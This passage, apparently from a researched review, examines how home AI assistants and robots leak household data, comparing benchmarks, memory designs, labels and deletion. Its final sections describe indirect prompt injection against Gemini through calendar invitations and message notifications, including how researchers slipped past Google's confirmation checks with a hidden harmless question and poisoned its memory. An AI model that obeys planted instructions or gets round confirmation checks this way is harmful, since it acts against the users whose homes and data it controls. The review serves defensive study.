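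AgentCIScope suggests something similar. On average, the 12 agents leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5%, compared with 29.4% for social security numbers and 17.1% for credit card details. Nobody tested door logs, but the time a teenager got home seems more like a booking detail than a card number. Models may therefore be most likely to leak the ordinary records that make up most of a home's data.

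Gupta and colleagues also tried different arrangements of agents, all with a strong instruction to protect privacy. Across eight models, a single agent with access to everyone's data shared an average of 36.8% of the facts it should have left out. When each person had an agent with separate data, and the agents spoke directly to each other, the average fell to 19.0%. The rate ranged from 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 47.5% for Kimi K2.5.

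Part of this improvement came from sharing less information overall. GPT-5.6 Sol gathered 97.0% of the facts it needed when it worked alone, but only 53.9% with separate agents. Even in the best combination of model and arrangement, 79.6% of runs either leaked something or missed a fact that the task required. For a household, these results support keeping the robot's and the house's data apart, though more errands would fail.

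Memory made the agents better at finding what they needed, but it also increased leaks. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, giving each agent a private memory and access to a shared one raised the share of facts exposed to the wrong person from 14.9–28.0%, depending on the privacy instruction, to 35.6–50.0%.

### Longer conversations

The robot may need to ask more than one question. If it is timing Mia's dinner, it might ask whether she is home, then when she usually gets back, then whether Thursdays are different. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether longer exchanges like this leak more. The researchers set up 4,410 pairings of agents, giving each agent its own file of invented memories. One agent started a conversation for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord, and the other played the landlord. The researchers measured how many inappropriate facts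 the first agent revealed in full.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model, leaked about 1.6% of those facts in a one-turn conversation and about 4.9% over six turns. A Qwen3 model with twice as many parameters stayed at about 2.4% in both cases, and Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. Most of the leaking happened in the first two turns, so a limit of five questions per errand would come too late to prevent much of it, although it would still help against a robot that pieces together information from several small answers.

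The model that started the conversation affected leak rates much more than the one that replied. Average rates ranged from about 1% to 4% across starting models, but only from 2.3% to 2.6% across replying models. If this holds for house systems, the family should worry more about the model that holds the records than about the one asking for them. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Sharma and colleagues measured leaks from the agent that opened the conversation, while in Q1 and Q2 the model with the records is the one being asked.

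Models that reason at length before answering leaked slightly more than similar models that don't (2.2% versus 1.8% in one pair). Models that shared more of the information the task required usually also leaked more. All the models in this study were fairly small and had open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them.

### When another agent has already shared something

People often confide in someone who has just confided in them, and agents may do something similar. In *Got a Secret?* (May 2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa put 2,533 agents on a simulated social network for 25 simulated days. The agents ran on GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, and each had an invented human user with a detailed private profile. A reply was eight times as likely to leak private information if the previous reply in the thread had done so (12.8% versus 1.6%).

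Some of this difference probably comes from the topic. More than 16% of posts in the introductions community leaked, compared with under 2% in some technical ones. A thread full of introductions would contain many leaks in a row even if the agents ignored each other, so the eightfold figure doesn't prove that one leak causes the next.

The equivalent in a home would be a robot adding background to a request, such as "Ben slept badly, so is he still in bed?" The home's assistant might then share more about Ben's night than it otherwise would. That seems plausible, but two machines doing an errand is a very different setting from thousands of agents chatting in public.

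### When several people can hear the answer

A robot that answers aloud in the kitchen discloses the answer to everyone there. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, June 2026) examines the written equivalent, using a benchmark of 562 workplace group chats. In each chat, an assistant speaks for one employee and remembers things that employee told colleagues in private.

The researchers gave each model two versions of the same chat and memories. The reply would go only to the person who wrote the last message in one version, and to the whole group in the other. In both, the researchers told the model who shouldn't learn the private information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of the private replies and 26.7% of the group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.9% and 23.5%. Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the seven models to leak slightly less often in the group replies, but it leaked more than 60%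 of the time in both versions.

When the model had to work out who shouldn't be told something, GPT-5.5 leaked information in 49.0% of group replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.1%. Five smaller open-weight models did so in 58% to 69%. A family can keep its data away from companies by running a small model on its own computer, but that model may be worse at keeping Ana's private business from Ben, or Mia's from a visitor.

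Ruzzetti and colleagues also gave the models simpler questions to find out what went wrong. The Llama models often failed to track who was in the conversation. The larger models usually tracked this correctly, but often misjudged what was suitable for the whole group. In many other cases, a model answered all the simpler questions correctly and still leaked the information. A house system could therefore answer questions about the family's privacy rules correctly and still break those rules while doing a job.

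### Do instructions help?

The most encouraging results come from AgentCIBench. Goel and Gurevych gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro three sets of privacy instructions. Without these instructions, the models leaked information in an average of 51.7% of the scenarios they attempted.

| Instruction | Leak rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51.7% |
| Read only what the task needs and leave out neighbouring items | 19.0% |
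| Name the recipient, and what suits that recipient, before writing | 16.2% |
| Check four points, including whether each item is necessary and suits the recipient | 15.8% |

Leaks fell by 33 to 36 points, and usefulness rose by 16 to 23 points. When the models had to name the recipient first, the share of replies that included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%.

The second instruction would be easy to add to a house system. Before answering Q1, the model would note that its reply goes to the robot, which only needs to know whether to go in and may repeat the reply to anyone nearby. For Q2, the note can draw only on what the request says, so if the request names the robot but not Ben, the model can't consider what suits Ben.

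*MuPPET* reports less encouraging results. A strict privacy instruction cut GPT-5.5's leak rate in group chats from 49.0% to 9.3%, but it also reduced the share of useful replies from 82.0% to 65.8%. The same instruction lowered the leak rate of Qwen3 8B, a small model, only from 69.2% to 58.5%. Asking Qwen3 8B to check each piece of information step by step lowered the rate to 32.8%, again with some loss of usefulness.

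The two studies' results on usefulness may differ because they measured different things. In *MuPPET*, a useful reply had to draw on the employee's remembered preferences, which often appear next to the private reason for them, so a cautious model might leave out both. In AgentCIBench, GPT-5.4 had refused many of the tasks, and clearer guidance may have led it to attempt more of them.

Other studies found that the benefit of a privacy instruction depends on the model and on where researchers measure leaks. On the simulated social network, an instruction not to disclose private information reduced GPT-5's leaking posts and replies from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. In a part of *AgentLeak* without attacks, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that a privacy instruction cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks inside the system only from 31% to 29%. This suggests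 that such an instruction may do little in a home where an assistant's replies go mostly to another machine.

#### Checking the message before it leaves

A separate program can also check each message before it goes out. Goel and Gurevych tried a filter model that was not given the task and removed anything it classified as private. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of scenarios, but usefulness fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter removed too much. For Q1, a filter like that might delete the fact that the bedroom is occupied.

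Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter looks up whether the particular recipient may have the information. It reduced the share of prohibited disclosures that got through from 96.7% to 29.25%. It preserved 94.1% of the permitted disclosures, whereas removing every sensitive item preserved only 20.5%. Nearly all the remaining leaks happened because the filter didn't recognise the private information in the message, so it never checked the recipient. For example, Ana's headache is easier to catch in a message that uses the word "headache" than in one that says she "needed to get away from the light".

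### Why the percentages can't be compared

It would be convenient to line up these results and pick the safest model, but the researchers counted different things.

| Test | Setting | What the leak rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| El Yagoubi and colleagues, *The Interlocutor Effect* | Requests for sensitive records | Answers with any leak |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues, *AgentLeak* | Two agents sharing a professional task | Runs with a leak in the messages or the final answer |
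| Gupta and colleagues, *PiSAs* | Teams that share a system | Private facts that came out |
| Sharma and colleagues, *Loose Lips* | Two agents in conversation | Private facts that came out |
| Priyanshu and colleagues, *Got a Secret?* | Simulated social network | Posts and replies with any leak |
| Ruzzetti and colleagues, *MuPPET* | Workplace group chats | Replies with any leak |
| Goel and Gurevych, AgentCIBench | One person's apps | Scenarios with any leak |
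| Guo and colleagues, AgentCIScope | Office, messaging and travel apps | Tasks with any leak |

Suppose a model is given ten private facts in a task and has a 5% chance of disclosing each one, independently of the others. The same behaviour would give a leak rate of 5% in a test that counts facts disclosed, and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) in one that counts tasks with at least one disclosure.

The choice of scenarios matters at least as much. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than most models in *PiSAs*, but every task in AgentCIScope was chosen because that model leaked on it. AgentCIBench also searched for scenarios likely to make an agent leak, and Goel and Gurevych advise readers to use its rates only to rank agents, not to estimate how often they would leak in real use. By contrast, there was no particular reason to include anything private in most posts on the simulated social network, which helps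 explain why only 1.8% of replies leaked overall.

The tests also depend on someone's judgement of what is private. In *PiSAs*, people reviewing the labels agreed with 86.5% of the relevance labels and 80.6% of the labels for who may see a fact. Language models also did much of the scoring, though the researchers checked samples against human judgements and mostly found good agreement.

None of the eight tests in the table used a home. AgentCIBench comes closest, with its shopping and to-do lists, but it has no door lock, motion sensor or robot, and no other residents with a claim to the same records. Ruzzetti and colleagues say family groups may follow different and less explicit norms, which their workplace chats don't cover. A home version of these tests would also need an answer key. Most people could probably agree on one for Ana's headache. For Q2, somebody would have to decide whether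 telling Ben about Mia's week is a leak or a correct answer, and Ben and Mia would disagree.

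## Should a robot and a house system share one memory?

A robot and a house system probably should not share one memory, although sharing a small part of their data can be useful. For Ana and Ben's household, the best design seems to be two private memories plus a shared area that holds only what somebody has chosen to put there. No study cited here compared such designs in a home, so the evidence comes from business software and simulated users. Whichever design the family picks, the robot keeps a copy of every answer it gets, and that copy is harder to control than the original record.

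### Three designs for the household

If the robot and the house system share one memory, both write everything to the same store, and the three queries are no longer requests between machines. The robot looks up Mia's arrival times the same way it looks up what Ben likes for breakfast, and no other system can block the lookup.

If the robot and the house system have separate memories, each keeps its own records and has to request the other's. Alternatively, each can keep some records private while both read from a shared store, which might hold the shopping list, the floor map, the heating schedule and which rooms are occupied now.

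| Design | What becomes easier | What the other machine can read by default | What a single fault can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common memory | Any errand that needs both machines' records | Everything, including the door log and what Ben said last night | Potentially the whole memory |
| Separate memories with requests | Refusing, limiting or logging a query | Nothing until it asks | One wrong answer, or one machine's records |
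| Private memories plus a shared area | Q1 and routine housework | Whatever is in the shared area | Any private item that ends up in the shared area |

A shared memory would save some work. If Ben tells the robot that he is away this weekend, the house can turn the heating down without sending Q3, and if Joan changes her day, somebody has to update the record only once. But the house would also have Ben's complaint about Mia's grades, and might repeat it to anyone who talks to the wall speaker.

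Separate memories are closer to what families asked for in the sessions with Wen and colleagues, and in *PiSAs* agents with separate data leaked less. The shared area is a compromise, but it has a drawback for Q1. Once it holds current occupancy, the robot can check whether the bedroom is occupied without sending the house a request, so the house can't count the checks unless the shared area keeps an access log.

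### What separate assistants cost the group

Separate assistants can interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where people had to share something scarce: a computing budget, a queue for code changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The study measured how well the group did, not what the agents disclosed, so it can't show which arrangement is more private.

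A single agent serving everyone did better in every setting. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result this way, and 30% when each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

The group orders are the closest to family life. Assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people edited a shared food cart or booking, and one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did. Poor communication was only part of the reason, since the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94–99% of completed team runs. However, it had the request in view when it ordered in only 47–67% of them. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran them without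 the block.

The clinic results give some support for a shared area. The agents could all read the same patient notes and calendar, and for four of the five models, teams that couldn't send messages did at least as well as teams that could. Better instructions helped more, raising the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

Ana and Ben's machines could have similar conflicts, for example if Ana wants the robot to cook at six and Ben wants it to clear the garage. A shared timetable for the robot would help, and it wouldn't need to include the door log or anyone's conversations.

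### AIM: a model decides what is private

Someone or something has to decide what goes into the shared area. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, a paper from Microsoft published in September, give that job to a language model. Their memory service works roughly as follows:

1. The model reads a user's message and decides whether to create, read, update or delete a memory, to do several of these, or to do nothing.
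2. If there is something to remember, the model extracts the facts.
3. It labels each fact private or public. Its instructions treat group events, announcements and shared resources as public, and treat preferences, individual schedules, direct messages, health and money as private.
4. It checks whether the fact is already in memory. It compares a private fact only with the same user's private facts, so that the comparison can't leak anything.
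5. When a user asks a question, the search index considers only the memories that pass this test:

```
visible(u, m) = (m is public) or (m is private and u owns m)
```

Suppose Joan asks what Ben said last night. AIM's instructions are for the model to perform no memory operation when someone requests another person's private information, so it shouldn't search. If it searches anyway, the index leaves out Ben's private memories, so the model never sees them. Joan can't delete them either, because only the person who created a memory can change or delete it.

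A robot's maker could use the same method to keep family members' memories separate. The robot would have a single index, and the results would depend on who was asking. The robot would still need to recognise the speaker correctly.

#### The test and its results

The researchers' test, MUMBench, has 672 interactions between 93 simulated users and a chatbot, covering coding, customer support, education and travel. GPT-4o wrote the interactions and people checked each one. Sixty of the interactions are attempts to reach another user's information. The interactions run in order, so if the system fails to store a memory early on, it can make errors later.

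Five models took the test three times each. The table shows three of them.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct private or public label | 96.0% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| Exactly the expected memory operations | 52.7% | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| Expected operations, allowing for earlier mistakes | 68.2% | 70.5% | 65.1% |

(The paper's summary gives 96.0%, 58.8% and 70.5% together, but the first figure comes from GPT-5.4 and the other two from GPT-5.4-mini.)

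A 4% error rate is low for a chatbot but more worrying in a home, where a robot that stores 50 facts in a week would mislabel about two. The score doesn't distinguish private facts marked public, which everyone can then read, from public facts marked private, which are only a nuisance. In both cases, the index applies its rule correctly to the wrong label. The results tables also don't give a separate score for the 60 attempts to reach someone else's information, which would be the most useful figure for Q3.

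AIM's idea of an owner doesn't fit Mia's case well. If Ben tells the robot that Mia went to the clinic, the memory belongs to Ben, and Mia can neither read nor delete it. Nobody tells the system what is in a door log, so the household would have to choose an owner for it. Public memories are visible to every user, including Joan. Johnson and colleagues suggest, as future work, limiting them to particular groups. They warn that any user can add false public information, so a visitor could falsely tell the robot that Joan has moved her visits to Friday.

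### When the software ignores the label

Even a correct label does nothing if the software fails to check it. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found this problem in a working product in May. They tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents, which the same team built. They define four ways for a shared memory to fail, which in the household might look like this:

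- Leakage: Joan's assistant gets a memory meant only for Ana's.
- Stale information: Ana moves Joan's visit to Friday, but the robot still expects her on Tuesday.
- Contradiction: the memory holds both days, and the robot can't tell which is right.
- Lost origin: the robot has stored that Mia hates fish, and nobody can find out who said so.

They state the guarantee against leakage as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, where *a* is an agent, *m* is a memory and *G* is the set of rules in force:

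m ∈ results(a) ⟹ auth(a, scope(m), G)

An agent may receive a memory only if the rules allow that agent to see it, however the memory is fetched. A memory's scope can be one agent, a group of agents or a whole customer account. To enforce the rules, the service identifies the calling agent by its key and ignores any identity the agent claims. It should then apply the rules to the search results, set aside outdated versions and add each memory's origin.

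#### What they measured

The researchers set up four groups of six agents, planted secrets in each group and made 192 attempts to read them. The rules should have blocked 164 of these attempts, but searches returned the secret in 72 of them (43.9%). Searches also missed the secret in 4 of the 28 attempts where the agent was entitled to it. These searches used a key for the whole account and named the group as a filter. In another test, 80 searches produced no leaks between groups, so the rate evidently depends on how the test is set up.

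A smaller test with the agents' own keys gave a clearer result. One agent asked for another group's memory by its identifier and got it, which the rules should have prevented. The service had identified the agent correctly but checked only that the agent and the memory belonged to the same account. The operator fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, all 36 forbidden requests failed and all 36 permitted requests between groups succeeded. A refused agent now gets a "not found" message, which doesn't reveal whether the memory exists.

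A family would probably have one account. The faulty check would have kept out a neighbour's robot, but not Joan's assistant if the family had added it to their system.

The service did better at tracing origins, reconstructing all 50 chains of four linked memories with the right author at every step. It also marked the older memory outdated in all 90 cases where it accepted two conflicting ones. But a duplicate filter had already rejected 206 of the 400 memories, partly because contradictory statements can look almost identical. "Joan comes on Tuesday" and "Joan comes on Friday" differ by one word, so such a filter could discard the correction.

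Margalit and colleagues tested their own service on a single account and didn't compare it with others. They published both the faults and the successes.

### Private unless somebody shares it

AIM lets a model decide what is public. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that all memory start out private. Sharing would require a list of named recipients, a workspace limited to one task, or an export that a person has approved. Highly sensitive memories would never pass automatically from one agent to another. Even for shared memories, the system would keep a separate access log for each agent.

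For Q3, Ben could approve an export of the two dates when he is away. For Q1, the robot and the house system could use a laundry workspace that lists only which bedrooms are free.

This default leads to the less harmful mistake. If Ben forgets to share his dates, the family heats an empty house for a weekend, but if AIM wrongly marks his conversation public, Joan may hear it, and nobody can undo that. The default also leads to more requests for approval, which the family could reduce by giving standing permission for harmless items such as the shopping list.

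"Private" here means private to one agent, though, and the robot serves everyone. Its private memory contains remarks by Ana, Ben, Mia and Joan, so it would also need something like AIM's filter to keep each person's remarks separate. The design also depends on the agent having no other route to the stored data, which is hard to ensure when two companies make the machines. Zou and colleagues list an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems among their contributions, but no experiment.

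### After the robot has the answer to Q2

Suppose the family allows Q2 once, and on Monday the house sends Mia's seven arrival times to the robot. On Tuesday, Joan asks the robot how Mia has been. The house's permissions only controlled whether the robot could get the records, so they don't stop it from telling Joan when Mia came home on Thursday night.

Information-flow control is meant for this situation. It attaches a label to the data and checks the label wherever the data could leave. The house might send the times with this label:

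```
about:    Mia
readers:  Ana, Ben
expires:  Monday, 23:59
```

When the robot combines two records, only people who may read both may get the result:

readers(result) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

For example, everyone may see the dinner plan, but only Ana and Ben may see the arrival times. If the robot combines them into "Dinner is late on Thursdays because Mia gets home at about ten", only Ana and Ben may hear that sentence. The robot's software then checks the label at each exit:

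- Loudspeaker: if Joan is in the room, the robot sends the answer to Ben's phone instead.
- Other agents: the cleaning robot gets nothing, because it works for people who aren't all on the list.
- The maker's servers: the maker isn't on the list, so the robot has to put the sentence together on board.

Zhou and Zhang review several systems of this kind, including CaMeL and GAAP. CaMeL separates planning a task from processing its data. Its interpreter tracks which values each result depends on and checks the rules whenever the agent calls a tool. GAAP keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which could help if someone asks for Mia's week one day at a time.

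Labels can do little to keep the times from the robot's maker if the robot's language model runs on the maker's servers, because the times reach those servers as soon as the model reads them. The house system would have to treat the maker as a recipient before answering Q2, and either refuse or send only "late once". It also can't force a robot from another company to follow the label.

Sometimes a restriction should be relaxed. Ana may decide that Joan ought to know about Thursday, for instance because Joan will be at home with Mia this week. Engineers call this kind of authorized release declassification. The permission should come from Ana or Ben, and arguably Mia, but not from the robot.

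#### Why one label for a whole session fails

The simplest way to label a conversation is to give all of it the strictest label that any part needs. Zou and colleagues show the problem with a session that contains a preference, a private email and text from a website. A similar session with the robot might look like this:

| Item | Reliable? | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben likes dinner at seven | Yes | Everyone in the home |
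| Mia's arrival times | Yes | Ana and Ben |
| A recipe from a website | No | Everyone in the home |

A single label has to take the worst value from each column, so the whole session is marked unreliable and visible only to Ana and Ben. The robot can't tell Joan when dinner is, and it can't safely act on Ben's preference, because the preference now has the same status as text from an unknown website. After a few days of mixed conversations, most of the robot's memory would be unusable.

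AgentKernel would label each item separately. It splits the conversation by source, picks out possible memories, and works out which sources support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive label those sources justify. Ben's preference stays available to everyone, while access to Mia's times is limited to her parents.

The weak point is identifying each memory's sources. Suppose the robot stores "serve dinner at ten on Thursdays". If the software records Ben's preference as the source but misses the door log, Joan may see the entry and infer what the log recorded. A single label for the whole session would have prevented this, but Zou and colleagues accept the risk because that stricter approach makes so much memory useless.

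Labels also require someone to know in advance who should see what. *PrivacyFlow* questions whether any fixed rule can cover every situation. In its system, a model plans each disclosure before acting, considering what the recipient already knows and could infer. The paper tests this system on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. Without it, agents avoided leaks in 68.1–89.5% of individual tasks but in only 13.0–52.9% of whole sequences. With it, the share of sequences without a detected leak rose by 22 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model.

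The difference between single tasks and sequences matters for a robot that keeps Mia's times for months, because it has many chances to make a mistake. A household could use both methods. Labels would set firm limits on what may reach Joan or the maker, and the model would use its judgement within those limits.

### Why cancelling a token isn't enough

On Wednesday Mia finds out and objects, and Ana cancels the robot's token for the door log. The robot's next request fails but, as with unlinking an app from Google Home, the robot keeps what it has already saved. Zhou and Zhang point out that stored data needs its own controls, and that nobody can recall what has already reached another person. By Wednesday, the arrival times could be in several places:

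- the robot's record of its conversation with Ben
- a summary, such as "Mia was late on Thursday"
- a search index that stores the text as numbers
- a saved prompt on the maker's servers
- a routine, such as serving dinner later on Thursdays
- a message on Ben's phone

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes deletion as a cascade through stores like these, although systems often treat it as a single operation.

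In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a record is deleted but a summary derived from it is not. They gave an agent an invented secret code, let the system summarize its memory, and then deleted the original record. When they asked for the code, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave it in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never received the code never produced it.

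Removing every full copy of the code didn't solve the problem. In another test, the parts of the code remained in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them, and three models rebuilt it in 62–99% of cases. A robot could similarly work out that Mia was late on Thursday by combining "Mia was late once last week" with a note that she was home by seven every day except Thursday.

The researchers then had the system record which sources went into each summary. When it deleted a source, it also deleted every summary that used it or rebuilt the summary without it. No secrets came back in the settings they tested this way. But these tests had complete source records and summaries that copied the original text word for word, while a household robot is likely to paraphrase and combine what it hears. *Always-On Agents* warns that summaries of that kind may destroy the links to sources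 that deletion relies on. *MemShift* (2026) finds that withdrawing consent for derived memories requires a full list of what each one depends on, and that a list of what the software read is only an approximation.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion as removing both the content and any messages derived from it. Under that definition, fulfilling Ana's request would also require reversing the change to Thursday's dinner.

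#### Permissions that depend on other permissions

If the robot has passed its access to the assistant on Ben's phone, cancelling the robot's token should end the assistant's access too. In AgentKernel, withdrawing an agent's credential also cancels every credential issued under it. But an agent with two independent permissions may not lose access when one is cancelled. Zhou and Zhang describe a system in which an agent keeps its access as long as one valid route remains. Similarly, the robot's app kept working through Ana's Google connection after Ben deleted his.

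An agent can apply these rules only if it has recorded how it got its permissions. A memory such as "I may read the door log" doesn't include that. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tested whether language models keep the necessary details in memory. In tests where cancelling one permission should have cancelled others, Gemma, one of the models, saved memories with errors in 55 of 64 runs. It seems safer to keep these records in ordinary software.

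#### Expiry dates and duties to delete

If records have expiry dates, no one has to remember to delete them. The house could require the robot to delete Mia's times at the end of the day, and anything derived from several records could expire on the earliest of their dates. Without such a rule, the robot's copy may outlast the original in the house's database.

The robot's maker may also have a duty under the EU Data Act to delete the times. The family can't inspect the maker's servers, but it can try a simple version of the test by Saleh and colleagues by asking the robot, in a new conversation, when Mia came home that Thursday.

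If the robot answers correctly, the deletion has failed, unless the robot looked up the time elsewhere. If it doesn't answer, the family has learned less, because a different question might still get the answer. Even the researchers' scoring program sometimes missed the secret when the model gave it in an unexpected format.

Both protections depend on the maker's software doing what it should. The house system has more control over the data before it answers. If it had sent "late once" instead of the seven times, the robot would have much less to delete.

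### A log of queries is sensitive too

An access log would let Ana see that the robot read the door log on Ben's behalf on Monday, and where it sent the answer. She could then tell Mia and work out which copies to delete. A useful entry would list the machine, the person it acted for, the kind of record, the stated purpose, the time and every recipient.

Over several months, those entries become another record of family life. Q1 entries show when the robot needed to enter the bedroom and, if the log includes the answers, when someone was in there. Q2 entries show when Ben began to worry about Mia. If Mia asks what the robot has stored about her, the log will also record her question, and Ben may be able to read it.

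*PrivacyFlow* describes a small pilot study in which an agent tasked with forwarding integration logs from a smart building sent biometric data and restricted-area entry records to an outside supplier. A repair technician who asks for the robot's logs could likewise receive much more than the fault report.

The log should therefore record that the house answered, but not what the answer was. Each resident could see the entries about themselves, and the robot's maker shouldn't receive the log by default. How long to keep the log is harder to decide. Deleting entries after a month limits what Ben can learn from them about Mia. But if Ben has been checking on Ana for a year, she may need the older entries to prove it.

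## How do boundaries between assistants fail?

A boundary between two assistants can fail even when the family has set every permission correctly. A robot may use Ana's access to answer Joan, or follow instructions a stranger has planted in a calendar. The robot's maker may run a server that never checks who owns which device. Answers that are harmless individually can also combine to reveal information that the home's system would have withheld. Researchers have shown planted instructions and a missing server check in products people had at home. In homes, the risks from misused access and combined answers are still mostly inferred from how the systems work.

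### Joan asks with Ana's authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. When a user gave the billing file's name, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

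It is hard to say which line of code was wrong. The compiler could have rejected names in its own directory, but somebody might have had a legitimate reason to use one. It could have rejected the billing file by name, but that wasn't the only sensitive file there. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler access to the directory. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, with no way to keep the two apart.

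This can also happen in a home without anyone meaning harm. Ana has given the robot a token that lets it read the front-door log for her. Joan, who has no right to the log, asks the robot when Mia got home on Thursday. The robot has a working token, so it sends the request. The token names only Ana and the robot, so nothing in the request shows that Joan asked, and the house returns the time.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy prefers capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described earlier. The company would give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and each user would supply a ticket for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file couldn't supply a ticket for it.

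When Joan makes a request, the robot should start with Joan's tickets. If she has one for bedroom occupancy but none for the door log, the robot has no valid ticket to present for the log. The robot still keeps Ana's ticket for Ana's errands, so ordinary software, not the language model, should match tickets to speakers.

In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues trace the failure to a permission that covers several resources when the request separately names just one. They propose narrowing the permission to that resource before using it, much like the attenuated tokens in an earlier section. This would stop a question about the bedroom from opening the door log, but it wouldn't stop the robot from narrowing Ana's ticket and using it to answer Joan.

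The draft also argues against banning agents from passing on permissions. If the valet robot can't give the cleaning robot its own ticket, it can ask the house for a record and relay it. The log will then show only the valet robot, so a ban may hide the cleaning robot's access without preventing it.

### Instructions hidden in an invitation

A language model receives both its user's request and the material it reads as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Someone who can write text that the model reads may therefore be able to give it instructions, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

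Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tried this on Google's Gemini assistants, using their own accounts and homes. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. In the home demonstrations, events went roughly as follows:

1. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini's calendar agent read the title.
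3. The victim thanked Gemini. Gemini took this as the signal to use its Google Home agent, which opened a window, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

Google had already built boundaries between these agents. Only the main model could start another agent, and each agent's working material stayed private. But the calendar agent had to pass its output, including the title, to the main model. A2A's opaque agents would have the same weakness, since hiding an agent's internal workings doesn't make its messages safe to obey.

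The attacks could also take data. In one, Gemini sent the titles of six meetings to a website, and in another it started a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using their own scale for harm and likelihood. They didn't try to extract a door log, but an assistant that can read both the family calendar and the house's history would give such an attack a way in and records to take.

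#### What Google changed and what got through

The researchers reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, including device control, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them working.

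In August 2025 the security company SafeBreach, where Yair worked, reported a way past the new defences, described in its *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). The planted text now arrived in message notifications from apps such as WhatsApp. Waiting for the user to say "thanks" now failed every time, apparently because Gemini checked whether the user's reply made sense as permission for the action. SafeBreach instead got Gemini to ask a harmless question alongside the one about the window, which was in a form the victim wouldn't notice or understand. The victim's "yes" to the harmless question then counted as permission to open the window.

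This version could also change Gemini's long-term memory, which the calendar attack had not done. In the demonstration, Gemini stored a false name for the user. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this memory is tied to the account, so a false fact also affects Gemini on the victim's other devices. SafeBreach also had Gemini schedule a daily reading of the victim's recent messages. Google confirmed in November 2025 that improved classifiers had stopped the attacks.

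In January, TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* (2026) reported that another security company, Miggo, had since found a way to extract private calendar data with an invitation. According to Android Authority, the attack worked despite the changes Google made after the original research, and Google has now blocked it too.

Google repaired each hole that researchers reported, so these tests don't show that Gemini is open to the same attacks today. They do suggest that a household shouldn't assume the latest repair will be the last. Nassi and colleagues had estimated that an attacker facing a full set of defences would need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and several months. SafeBreach needed some carefully worded messages, less than two months after Google's statement. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google's defences differed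 from the set in the estimate, but the estimate was itself an untested judgement.

#### Limits that don't depend on the model

Two of the defences that Nassi and colleagues propose would suit the household well. The first stops an assistant that has read outside material from starting another agent until the user confirms. The second uses software to compare what the assistant would do with and without that material, and checks with the user when the two plans differ. Suppose Ana asks what is on this week. If the assistant requests the door log only when one particular invitation is in the calendar, something is wrong with the invitation.

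In SafeBreach's attack, the model wrote the confirmation question, so the attacker could influence what the user heard. It would be safer for ordinary software to show a fixed message on Ana's phone, such as "Send last week's door log to the robot?", and accept a reply only there.

The confirmation should cover reading as well as acting, because the button that Nassi and colleagues recommend for reversing an unwanted operation could close a window but could not make Mia's arrival times private again.

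### A missing check on the maker's server

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal had tried to steer his new DJI Romo, a robot vacuum with a camera and microphone, using a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

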